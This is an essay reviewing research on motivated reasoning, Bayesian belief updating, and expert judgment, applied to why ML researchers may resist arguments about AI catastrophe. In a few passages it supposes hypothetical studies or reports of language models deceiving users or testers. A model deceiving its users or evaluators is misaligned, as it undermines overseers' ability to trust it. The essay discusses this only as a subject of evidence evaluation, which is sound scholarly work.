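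Reviewers disagree about how to classify the result of Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). Stagnaro and colleagues call it mixed, while the philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), list the study among those that did not find the effect.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their experiment to answer Kahan's objections. They preregistered their plan, recruited twice as many people as the original study, and checked with one of that study's authors that the sample would be representative enough. Each participant saw the numbers from the original study, applied to gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

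Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate participants were also more accurate, and numeracy helped just as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones. The two estimates of its effect were 0.110 and 0.111, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.94).

Only about a fifth of these people, some 470, saw the gun control version, so Kahan could reply that it is a weaker test of his original result than the overall sample suggests. Their answers leaned the opposite way from his prediction, with a political gap of 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it, but this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.089). The answers on taxation leaned towards his prediction, also without reaching significance.

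Reviewers count different studies, so a tally of successful and failed replications does not settle the dispute. Connor and colleagues list four successful replications, all but one of them American. Stagnaro and colleagues list one success by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. The failed replication with 2,355 people should carry more weight than most of the others, because it is large and its design meets the objections that Kahan's side raised to earlier ones.

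Even the simpler bias does not always appear. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports an experiment in which 1,114 people interpreted data on subjects such as masks, lockdowns and vaccines. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every subject, although the pandemic had bitterly divided the parties. By contrast, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) found biased judgements about climate change, but its test of whether numeracy enlarged the bias was inconclusive.

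### Motivation to reason without motivated reasoning

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre argue that even if the effect is real, it would not support identity-protective cognition. They reach this conclusion by following Kahan's own explanation step by step.

A numerate liberal looks at the table of cities above, and at first glance the ban seems to be linked to more crime. They don't like this result, so they work out the percentages and find that the ban was linked to less crime. A less numerate liberal has the same reason to check but gets the arithmetic wrong. If the column headings are swapped, both liberals like their first impression, and neither checks it.

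Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as giving evidence more or less weight depending on whether it suits one's group. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point out that no participant does this in this account of the experiment. The numerate liberal who felt threatened did the calculation correctly, as they would have for a skin cream. The people who felt comfortable made a common mistake and did not reconsider it. Politics gave some participants a motive to reason but did not distort their reasoning.

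The explanation also doesn't account for the skin cream problem, where numerate people often do the calculation even though they have no group to defend. If the absence of a threat is enough to make them stop thinking, they should have stopped there too. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that on a political subject people may avoid calculating because they are afraid of what they might find. Such people would be avoiding evidence rather than examining it and judging it in a distorted way.

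The strength of this objection depends on how broadly one defines motivated reasoning. Suppose an ML researcher looks for bugs only when a new method performs worse than expected, and 4 of 20 results contain bugs, two that make the method look better and two that make it look worse. If the researcher finds and fixes the two that make it look worse, every check was sound, but the paper still exaggerates how well the method works. Most people would say that the researcher's hopes influenced the conclusion. On a broad definition, then, Kahan's mechanism is motivated reasoning, although it works through the choice of what to check.

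The objection is stronger against the claim that the numeracy effect can show why people check results. Someone might check a result because it threatens their group or because it contradicts what they already had reason to believe, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In Kahan's experiment, numerate people who felt threatened became more accurate because they checked the data. The unwelcome truths they missed were ones that looked welcome at first glance. Essays arguing that AI could cause human extinction usually have that conclusion in the title, so a researcher who found one threatening would probably examine it closely. Kahan's mechanism implies that this scrutiny should help the researcher judge correctly whether the argument is good.

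A different mechanism is needed to predict that a skilled researcher will reject a sound argument after studying it. It would be closer to the one Taber and Lodge proposed, in which people use their knowledge to think of objections to arguments they dislike. The table of cities is a poor test of that mechanism because anyone who does the division gets one right answer and has nothing left to object to, whereas arguments about future AI systems always leave room for objections.

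### An audience selected for skill

Most of these tests found the political bias, but the claim that skill increases it looks doubtful. Kahan also has survey evidence, which the failed replications do not affect. The Cultural Cognition Project reports that religious and nonreligious Americans disagree more about evolution the better they do on a test of reflective thinking. But a survey cannot show how the disagreement arose. People who enjoy thinking may have read more about evolution, and religious and nonreligious people may have read different books.

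The largest independent test of motivated numeracy suggests that numerate people are about as biased as everyone else, and more often right. This matters for outreach because ML researchers are selected for quantitative skill. If motivated numeracy were well established, an advocate could reasonably expect them to be more biased than the general public about any claim that had come to signal group identity. An advocate who tells a sceptical researcher that clever people are the best at fooling themselves is relying on a weak finding, and the same argument would apply to the advocate, who may be just as numerate.

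These experiments included few people as numerate as a typical ML researcher. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre note that the effect seems to fade among the extremely numerate in Kahan's own data, though there must have been few such people. Numeracy is also a general skill and may not work the same way as expertise in the disputed subject. Researchers have studied that kind of expertise in judges and scientists.

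Repeating the experiment with ML researchers would require a harder problem. Ballarini and Sloman also showed their students scatterplots, but had to discard the answers because more than 90% were correct, too many for any bias to be likely to show. Most ML researchers would probably find the table of cities just as easy. An experimenter could instead show them results from a realistic but fictitious study of whether a training method makes models more deceptive, with a tempting misreading built in, and swap the labels for a randomly chosen half of the researchers. The results would show the bias if researchers who dismiss AI risk caught the misreading more often when it made the method look dangerous, and those who fear AI caught it more often when it made the method look safe. Comparing junior and senior researchers would then give some indication of whether expertise increases the bias.

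## Telling motivated resistance from ordinary disagreement

An experiment with swapped labels, like the one just proposed for ML researchers, could show that people who dismiss AI risk find more fault with a study when it makes a training method look dangerous, but not why they do. They may be protecting their standing among colleagues, or they may have good reason to think the method is safe, in which case they should suspect that an alarming result is wrong.

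### The identification problem

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that two standard experimental designs do not isolate the effect of a motive, because random assignment does so only if it changes nothing else that matters. In Outcome Switching, experimenters describe identical methods as reaching a conclusion that participants will like or one that they will dislike. This also changes how well the conclusion fits with what participants already believe. In Party Cues, experimenters attribute identical information to a friendly or an unfriendly source, which also changes how much reason participants have to trust the source.

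Someone can believe a claim because they want to or because of earlier evidence, and they respond to new evidence in much the same way in either case. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, call this problem observational equivalence. They trace awareness of it back to at least 1993 and also cite a 2019 discussion by Druckman and McGrath.

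An invented example shows how much prior belief can matter. Suppose four in five experiments on training methods are sound and give the right answer, while one in five has a hidden flaw and is equally likely to come out either way. A sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain method makes models deceptive. For the sceptic, the probability that an experiment is sound and finds deception is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the probability that it is flawed and finds deception is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If an experiment does find deception, the sceptic should put the chance that it is flawed at 0.10 ÷ 0.14, or about 71%. If it finds none, the chance is about 12%. For a colleague who started at 95%, these two figures would be reversed.

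The two can disagree about which paper is flawed without either having a motive, and both should still move towards the evidence. The sceptic who reads that the method causes deception should move from 5% to 32%. So when Lord and colleagues found that students rated unwelcome studies of the death penalty lower, the ratings alone did not prove that the students were motivated. But the sceptic's 5% could come from years of wishful thinking, and we couldn't tell that from how the sceptic read the new paper.

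### Weak arguments that lower belief

If a researcher's estimate of AI risk falls after they hear an argument for that risk, this looks more like motivated resistance than if the estimate rises too little, because an argument for a claim should count at least slightly in its favour. But listeners also learn from what a speaker leaves out, so lowering the estimate can be reasonable if they expected a stronger argument.

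Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing catastrophe and goes to hear a leading advocate for taking the risk seriously. The researcher expects advocates to have a strong case if the risk is real, but knows that clever people sometimes make a strong case for something false.

| | If the risk is real | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a strong case | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Probability of a weak case | 0.2 | 0.6 |

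The case turns out to be weak. By the rule for changing one's mind given earlier, known as Bayes' rule,

new odds = (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (0.2 ÷ 0.6) = 1/19 × 1/3 = 1/57

Odds of 1 to 57 correspond to a probability of about 1.7%. The talk has backfired in the strict sense, although the researcher did not want to reach any particular conclusion. A strong case would have raised the estimate to about 9.5%.

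How far the estimate falls depends on what the researcher expected. If they thought this advocate would probably give a weak talk whether or not the risk is real, with probability 0.7 if it is and 0.75 if it is not, the estimate would fall only to 4.7%.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, tested this kind of reasoning on 95 Cardiff undergraduates, who rated whether a fictitious applicant should get a place to study mathematics, before and after reading a reference. When the applicant's maths teacher wrote only that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart", ratings fell. When a tutor who met him once a term wrote the same thing, ratings did not reliably change, presumably because the tutor would not have known how good he was at maths. When the maths teacher had already praised his mathematical ability, the remark about punctuality raised ratings.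 The difference between the teacher and the tutor is less certain than the other results because it was significant only on a one-sided test.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, found clearer evidence in a game. A contestant saw five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, that were hidden from a judge, and could show the judge one of them. One kind of contestant won if the judge decided the average length was above 5 inches. A 6-inch stick is weak evidence of that, because if it is the longest of the five, and the others could be any length up to 6 inches, the average is probably nearer 4.

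The 723 participants first predicted which sticks a contestant would show, and later acted as judges. About two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. After seeing a weak stick, this group gave an average rating of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, so the evidence had backfired. The remaining participants gave an average rating of 50.1. Participants had no obvious reason to want the sticks to be long or short, so motivated reasoning is an unlikely explanation for the backfire.

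A weak analogy may do more harm in a talk by a famous scientist than in one by a student, because audiences expect better arguments from the scientist. It should do less harm among people who have already heard the best arguments.

The calculation starts after the researcher has judged the case weak, and a motive could have influenced that judgment. Someone who would prefer AI to be safe might hear a strong case, judge it weak, and then apply Bayes' rule correctly. A fall from 5% to 1.7% could therefore occur with or without motivated reasoning.

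### Evidence that pushes people apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014) that the same evidence can push two groups' beliefs further apart even when both groups follow Bayes' rule.

For the death penalty study, they suppose each reader assumed that researchers' opinions can colour their results and that most experts disagreed with the reader. A supporter might be 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. In the model, if expert opinion is correct, each study has a 90% chance of giving the right answer, so two studies will conflict only 18% of the time. If expert opinion is wrong, each study has a 50% chance of being right, and two will conflict half the time.

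A pair of conflicting studies is therefore a sign that the experts are wrong, which suggests to the supporter that the death penalty works. With these numbers, the supporter's estimate rises from 80% to about 88%. The estimate of an opponent with the mirror-image assumptions falls from 20% to about 12%.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the results cannot rule out that the students reasoned like this. When they simulated situations of this general kind with randomly chosen probabilities, the simulated people moved apart in only about 5% to 12% of cases. Later experiments also mostly failed to reproduce the death penalty result, so there may be little to explain in that example.

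Another of their examples, a 1991 experiment, is closer to disputes about AI. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was dangerous. The incident is reassuring if safe plants often have small faults and contain them, but alarming if safe plants hardly ever have faults. ML researchers could disagree in the same way about a report that testers caught a model trying to deceive them.

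Bayes' rule justifies only some changes of this kind, because someone who follows it cannot expect in advance to come away less worried on average. Before the talk in the earlier example, the researcher gave a strong case a 42% chance and a weak case a 58% chance, so their expected estimate after the talk was 0.42 × 9.5% + 0.58 × 1.7%, or about the 5% they started with. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst points out that on standard Bayesian assumptions predictable polarization must be irrational, whatever background beliefs people hold. Dorst thinks it can be rational, but only if some of those assumptions are given up. A researcher who could predict that any talk on AI risk, good or bad, would make them more dismissive would have to defend the change in a similar way or admit to a bias.

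### Signs of a motive

The most convincing evidence of motivated reasoning would be resistance that varies with what a person stands to lose, while their prior beliefs and the source stay the same. Little and Nunnari came close to this by changing only the order in which people learned things. Under Bayes' rule, the order of two pieces of information does not affect the final belief, but a person's motive can distort only what they read after they acquire it.

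In their first experiment, participants evaluated real ballot propositions. They read reasons for or against a proposition and were told, either before or after the reasons, that politicians from their own party or the other party had endorsed it. Participants found reasons more persuasive when they fitted their existing views. An endorsement from their own party moved their voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour. The endorsement mattered no more when it came before the reasons than after, so there was no sign that it had distorted how people read them. Participants may have followed their party because they thought it usually supports better policies, rather than out of partisan bias.

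In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Some learned their side before reading the information, and others only afterwards. Those assigned to argue in favour were more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those assigned to argue against. The difference was about 7% among people who learned their side after reading and nearly 12% among those who knew it beforehand. Preparing to argue seems to have affected how people took in the information.

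A researcher who has agreed to debate an advocate in public may therefore be more biased than one who reads an essay alone. The advocate has the same problem and has probably had it for longer. Little and Nunnari speculate that activists and politicians may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters, because they spend so much time arguing.

The same method could work with ML researchers. An experimenter could give them all a paper on dangerous behaviour in language models and tell them that a proposed rule based on the paper would restrict their own work. Half would learn about the rule before reading the paper and half afterwards. If those who knew beforehand were less convinced by the paper, their prior beliefs could not explain the difference.

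A double standard for methods is another possible sign of motivated resistance, though a less reliable one. A reviewer who accepts a reassuring result from 50 test prompts and rejects an alarming result from 50 may just want more evidence for a claim they find more surprising. The comparison is informative if the reviewer thought the two results equally likely beforehand.

In Thaler's 2024 experiment, as Little and Nunnari describe it, participants first gave an estimate that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message, possibly false, that the real answer was higher or lower. Because participants considered both directions equally likely, the message's content gave them no clue to whether it was true. They still tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they preferred. So motivated reasoning does exist, even if many experiments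 cannot detect it.

### Self-affirmation

Psychologists have also tried to remove the motive for resistance. According to self-affirmation theory, people resist threatening information to protect their sense of being good and capable. Writing about an unrelated value that matters to them, such as friendship, is supposed to reduce the need for that protection. An essay about friendship contains no evidence about AI, so writing one should not affect someone who rejects an argument purely on its merits. If it made researchers more receptive, that would suggest some of their resistance had been defensive.

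Self-affirmation has some support in health research. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015) pooled 144 tests of whether it made people accept health messages, intend to change their behaviour, or actually change it. It found small effects, comparable to those of other attempts to change health behaviour.

Several early studies suggested that self-affirmation could reduce partisan bias, but many were small. Eight research teams later combined 11 experiments, including unpublished ones, on outcomes such as conspiracy beliefs, false beliefs about facts, and hostility to the other party. Among the people who should feel threatened according to the theory, the pooled effect was 0.00 on a 0-to-1 outcome scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.006. The teams had extended the earlier work to new questions instead of repeating it exactly, and most had not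 checked whether participants felt threatened. Even so, consistent failure across 11 experiments makes self-affirmation a poor diagnostic tool. If it had no effect on a group of ML researchers, they might have had no defensive motive, or the exercise might not have worked.

A positive result would also need checking, because writing about friendship might just put people in an agreeable mood and make them accept bad arguments as well as good ones. An experimenter could test for this by giving some of the researchers a deliberately poor argument.

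### What the two sides disagree about

People may also reject an argument for AI risk because they think one of its premises is false. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied the content of these disagreements using interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose guests include many AI researchers. They had language models extract the guests' conclusions about AI risk and break the reasoning behind each one into premises. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments.

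On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired arguments from opposite sides and looked for root disagreements, which are conflicts over a premise that would remain even if every other difference were resolved. The table compares how often each type of premise was the subject of a root disagreement with how often it appeared in the arguments.

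| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The few remaining disagreements were about definitions. Koçak and colleagues sum up the main dispute as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something people design and can adjust as they go, while pessimists see its abilities and failures as going beyond what people can foresee.

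One of the pairs was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who considers the catastrophic risks overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They differ over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed breakthroughs throughout history, while Yampolskiy argues that an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt.

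Two people who care equally about human survival will give very different estimates of AI risk if one expects slow progress with recoverable mistakes and the other expects neither. Their disagreement needs no psychological explanation. A talk about how terrible extinction would be might leave a sceptic unmoved because the sceptic already agrees that it would be terrible.

The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of ML researchers, however, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them. About three quarters of the conclusions about AI risk depended on at least one unstated premise. The language models supplied these premises on the assumption that the guest was coherent, which could make a rationalisation look like a reasoned argument. Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why the guests argue as they do. Someone who wanted to dismiss the risk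 might well choose a causal claim about future machines, because nobody can check it yet.

One way to test whether a stated reason matters is to see whether the researcher's view changes when that reason fails. If a researcher says they are unworried because progress will be gradual, strong evidence of sudden progress should worry them. A researcher who raises a new objection each time an advocate answers the last one may be rationalising, or may have had several objections from the start. LeCun based his conclusion on three separate arguments, and could reasonably keep it if one failed. Asking researchers in advance for all their reasons, and how much their estimate of the risk would change without each one, would help distinguish the two cases.

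### Answering critics and explaining them

Calling critics defensive can be a way to avoid answering them. A researcher who argues that AI will improve gradually has made a claim about AI, and explaining the researcher's feelings, even correctly, doesn't answer it. A sceptic can just as easily say that advocates believe in catastrophe because it makes their work feel important. Little and Nunnari observe that both sides of a political dispute often end up equally confident that they are rational and that their opponents are biased.

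The alternative is to examine the objections themselves. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) restates three arguments that critics have made in the popular media as explicit premises and conclusions, then assesses whether the premises are true and whether the conclusions follow. This is necessary partly because hardly any scholarly work sets out the sceptical position rigorously. An advocate who has seen that position only in interviews and social media posts may mistake a briefly stated argument for an evasion.

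Those who favour psychological explanations can reply that motives and reasons often work together. A motive can determine where someone looks for mistakes, as with the researcher who checked only disappointing results for bugs, but the mistakes they find may still be real. An advocate who suspects a critic of overlooking flaws in reassuring papers can point out those flaws without mentioning the critic's motives.

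A speaker's motives matter more when the listener cannot check their reasons. A researcher might say only that, as an expert, they see no danger. If they would be equally likely to say this whether or not the danger was real, the statement should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. The same applies to an advocate who offers only alarm and whose salary depends on it.

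## Whether professional training protects judgment or gives it more to defend

An expert who sees no danger in AI but gives no reasons is asking others to trust their judgment. Professional training might make that judgment more trustworthy by teaching ML researchers which features of a problem matter, so that they can assess a claim about AI on its merits even if their colleagues would dislike the conclusion. But a career can also give people more to defend. Someone who has spent twenty years improving neural networks has a reputation and an income that depend on the field, and may take the claim that this work endangers everyone as an attack on both. Most of the experiments described so far cannot show which effect is stronger, because their participants were students or members of the public.

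### Judges, lawyers and two ambiguous laws

*"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) compared 253 American state judges with 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Everyone ruled on two invented cases that each depended on an ambiguous law. In each case, the researchers randomly varied a politically loaded detail that they, as lawyers, considered irrelevant to the right answer.

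In the first case, a law banned "depositing" junk or debris in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 large reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were helping migrants enter the United States illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers building a fence to keep migrants out. In the second case, a police officer had leaked confidential information, without knowing that the law forbade it, by warning a family planning centre that a job applicant secretly belonged to the opposing side of the abortion debate. In one version the centre gave information about abortion, and in the other it was a religious centre that counselled women on alternatives.

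Kahan and colleagues also measured everyone's cultural values on the scales described earlier. Among members of the public who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom, 77% ruled against the people helping migrants and 41% ruled against the fence builders. Among those who favoured equality and obligations to the community, the figures were 52% and 74%. The table shows how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values than when it did not. These estimates come from a statistical model that averages the two cases.

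| Group | Estimated bias | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 22 points | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 points | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 points | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 points | ±12 |

Whichever version they read, most judges and lawyers ruled that leaving the containers was not littering and that the officer had broken the law. The judges' true bias could plausibly lie between −17 and +7 points, so they may have had a small bias, but not one as large as the public's. The estimate for students is too imprecise to show whether they were unbiased or as biased as the public.

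General reasoning ability is unlikely to explain the judges' impartiality, at least on Kahan's theory. Judges score well above average on a test of reflective thinking, but Kahan had argued in his work on numeracy that good reasoners are more prone to defend their group's position. Kahan and colleagues instead credit professional judgment, which they describe as a trained ability to recognise patterns. A strong chess player sees at once which positions are promising, and a good doctor recognises a likely illness before deciding which tests to order. Similarly, a lawyer reading the littering case may notice that the owners meant to reuse the containers, and pay little attention to who the owners were.

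This ability did not seem to help outside the law. When the same judges rated how serious various risks to society were, those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom worried less about global warming than those who favoured equality and community. The judges also split along cultural lines over legalising marijuana. Lawyers and students were divided too, and neither practising law nor serving as a judge consistently narrowed the divisions.

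The risk ratings are weaker evidence than the rulings, because the researchers did not randomly vary anything about the risks. The ratings show that legal training does not make judges agree about the climate, but they do not show that judges disagree because they are protecting an identity.

The police officer case may not have tested the lawyers' impartiality much. Between 82% and 95% of the lawyers whose values should have inclined them toward opposite rulings found a violation, and people who think they know the answer have little reason to rely on their politics. The littering case left more room for bias, since between 25% and 40% of the lawyers compared found a violation, but the margin of error there was 22 points. If professionals are impartial mainly when their profession already has an answer, the experiment is weaker evidence about questions that divide the profession.

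### Sympathy, politics and personal experience in court

Other experiments suggest that judges follow the law less faithfully than this. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave real judges an appeal to decide, varying a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the original decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendants' characteristics.

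*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports that the decisions of these 31 federal judges followed sympathy for the defendant and not the law, while those of 91 students at elite law schools followed the law and not sympathy. If training protects judgment, the judges should have done better than the students. With only 31 judges, the result needs support from other experiments, and *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) does not fully provide it. In that experiment, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

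Sympathy can also sway judges whatever their politics. In *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015), bankruptcy judges were less willing to cancel a student's credit card debt if she had spent the money on a spring break holiday than if she had spent it on visiting her sick mother and buying her medicine. Liberal and conservative judges reacted alike. Kahan and colleagues argue that some of these details were legally relevant, since the reason for borrowing bears on whether the student meant to repay. Even if they are wrong, the result doesn't fit identity-protective cognition, which should push judges with opposing values in opposite directions.

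The largest test of political bias in judges mostly supports Kahan. *Judicial Politics and Decisionmaking* (2017), by Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, reports 25 experiments with more than 2,200 judges. The overall effect of ideology was either zero or about a quarter of a standard deviation. On a yes-or-no ruling that splits judges evenly, the larger effect is about 12 percentage points, which would matter to a defendant but leaves most rulings unchanged.

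Judges differ more in real rulings when a case touches on their own lives. In one study reviewed in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017), the oldest judges were roughly twice as likely as the youngest to side with people who complained of age discrimination. In another, judges with at least one daughter were 7% more likely than judges with none to vote for the woman in cases about issues such as sexual harassment, but the two groups did not differ in other cases. Politics probably doesn't explain the second result, because a child's sex is mostly chance, although people with more children are more likely to have a daughter.

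Personal experience might distort a judge's reading of the law, or it might help the judge understand what happened. Either way, these studies point to a limitation of the littering case, which had no consequences for judges as a profession. Asking judges whether people should be able to sue judges for bad decisions would be a closer parallel to telling ML researchers that their field is dangerous.

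### Psychologists and failed replications

Psychologists have had to judge unwelcome evidence about their own field. Over the past decade or so, large teams have repeated well-known psychology experiments but often failed to reproduce the results. In three of these projects, only 55% of 51 prominent findings held up. *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) used such replications to follow 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students to senior academics.

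Each psychologist read about three experiments that other teams were about to repeat, then estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial (larger than 0.1 standard deviations). Between a year and eighteen months later, they read the replication results and gave new estimates.

McDiarmid compared the new estimates with what Bayes' rule would imply for someone who fully trusted the replication. The model averages a person's original estimate and the replication's estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. In McDiarmid's example, a psychologist puts an effect at 0.25 and is 85% sure that it is above 0.1, which implies an uncertainty (a standard deviation) of about 0.145. The replication finds an effect of 0.05 with an uncertainty of 0.05. The weights are 1 divided by each uncertainty squared, so

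new estimate = (0.25 ÷ 0.145² + 0.05 ÷ 0.05²) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.145² + 1 ÷ 0.05²) ≈ 0.07

The replication gets more than eight times the weight of the original opinion, and the probability that the effect is above 0.1 should fall from 85% to about 27%.

The table shows the average probability that psychologists gave to a non-trivial effect, and the average that the model implied.

| What the replication should have done | Before | After | Bayesian model |
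|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Raised confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

On average, psychologists changed their estimates by about 60% as much as the model implied when they should have become less confident, and 40% as much when they should have become more confident. A wish to protect famous findings would explain the first shortfall but not the second. Some psychologists may have doubted the replications, which would justify a smaller change. But even those who rated a replication as high in quality and very similar to the original lowered their estimates only to 17%, when the model implied 4%. Perhaps people just avoid giving answers close to 0% or 100%.

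McDiarmid also looked for signs of motivated reasoning. Some of the psychologists, chosen at random, had predicted how various results would change their minds. If they resisted real evidence more than hypothetical evidence, they should have changed less than they predicted. Instead, they changed slightly more than predicted when their confidence should have fallen, and about 10 points more when it should have risen. They had also rated the replications' methods before seeing the results. Those who had believed most strongly in an effect did not clearly become more critical of the methods when the replication contradicted their belief, although there was a hint of this in one analysis.

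Psychologists who most wanted a finding to hold up lowered their confidence by more than others did. That comparison is misleading if they also started out more confident, so McDiarmid compared people with the same initial confidence. Each extra point on a five-point scale of personal investment then went with final confidence about 2.2 points higher (*p* = 0.04). At that rate, a psychologist with a strong preference for the finding would end up about 4 points more confident than one with no preference, while the average fall in confidence was 35 points. The effect is small even if it is real, and McDiarmid had not planned this analysis beforehand.

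These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade researchers with evidence. But most of the psychologists were probably judging other people's experiments, and someone whose career depended on one of the findings might have reacted differently. Concluding that one experiment was wrong is also a much smaller concession than concluding that one's field is dangerous.

### Scientists who change their minds too much

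Scientists may even overreact to data they collect themselves. Protzko and Simons (2019), in *How do scientists update their beliefs?*, described a study in which researchers in six large replication projects estimated the effect before collecting any data, after learning their own laboratory's results, and after learning everyone's. *How do Researchers Update Their Beliefs?*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same study, reports that the 214 scientists changed their beliefs more than the data warranted. Their belief in the hypothesis plummeted when a result was not statistically significant, largely regardless of the size of the measured effect.

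McDiarmid's psychologists changed their beliefs too little, while these scientists changed theirs too much. The results may differ because people trust data they gathered themselves, or because the two studies used different standards for how much a scientist should change. Neither study found scientists clinging to their old beliefs.

*Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* also offers some evidence against stubbornness. The hypothesis was that people would give too much weight to the first study they read about, but both undergraduates and academics gave the most weight to the result they saw last.

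Some of these errors probably come from poor statistical habits. According to *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* (2023), only about 2% of psychology researchers used Bayesian inference to combine the results of several replications. Many seemed to count the significant results and were too impressed if even one replication had succeeded.

Counting significant results can badly mislead researchers. Suppose four teams each test a theory, with an 80% chance of a significant result if it is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The probability that exactly one team gets a significant result is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³, or about 2.6%, if the theory is true, and 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³, or about 17%, if it is false. One significant result in four is therefore evidence against the theory by a factor of nearly seven, although a researcher might easily take it as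 partial support. ML researchers could make the same mistake with four tests of whether a model deceives its users, whichever answer they would prefer.

### Gamers and research on violence

The clearest evidence that people attack research to defend a group comes from video game players, who have no professional training in the research they attack. In *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*, Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2015) studied how players respond to research on whether violent games make people aggressive.

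In the main survey, 655 German students who had played video games in the past year helped to choose studies for what they thought was a new blog. Each read summaries of two studies, one finding that violent games increase aggression and the other finding that they do not. One study measured aggressive behaviour and the other used brain scans, and Nauroth and colleagues varied which method went with which conclusion. The students could like or dislike each study and post comments for or against it.

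Of the 655 commenters, 301 posted only criticism of the study that found harm, and 223 posted only criticism of the study that found no harm. Those who identified more strongly as gamers gave the study that found harm worse ratings (a correlation of .29) and made more criticisms of its methods (.16). Neither correlation was detectable for the study that found no harm. But committed gamers were also more likely to say that violent games do no harm, whichever study they commented on. As with the death penalty studies, they might have criticised the methods because the conclusion seemed wrong to them.

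In the next experiment, Nauroth and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. All 459 participants solved word puzzles and read the study that found that violent games increase aggression. The researchers then randomly assigned them to hear that gamers as a group had done better than average on the puzzles, to hear that they personally had, or to receive no feedback. Among those given no feedback, each extra point of identification with gamers on a six-point scale raised the odds of posting only criticism by 71%. Among those told that gamers had done well, identification no longer predicted criticism. Personal praise reduced criticism in general, but committed gamers remained the most critical.

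Skill at word puzzles has nothing to do with violence, so this is good evidence that some of the criticism served to defend gamers as a group. But it is a single experiment, and the disappointing record of similar research on self-affirmation is a reason for caution. Reading praise of their group seems to have made gamers less eager to attack the research in public, but it had no detectable effect on how people rated the study. If ML researchers behave the same way, their public attacks on AI risk papers could rise and fall with how they feel about their field, while their opinions of the papers stay the same.

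Nauroth and colleagues also suggest that gamers may criticise such research for a more practical reason, to stop governments from restricting games. A person can do that while reading the evidence without bias. The same could be true of an ML researcher who publicly disputes a paper because it might lead to bad regulation, or an advocate who keeps quiet about its flaws because it might lead to good regulation.

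### Is AI catastrophe inside the field?

The judges behaved very differently on statutes and on climate change, so how their results apply to ML researchers depends on whether judging a forecast of AI catastrophe is more like interpreting a statute or assessing climate change. The researchers' training should help them judge the forecast impartially if it is like a statute, but if it is like climate change, they may be no better protected from bias than anyone else with a good education.

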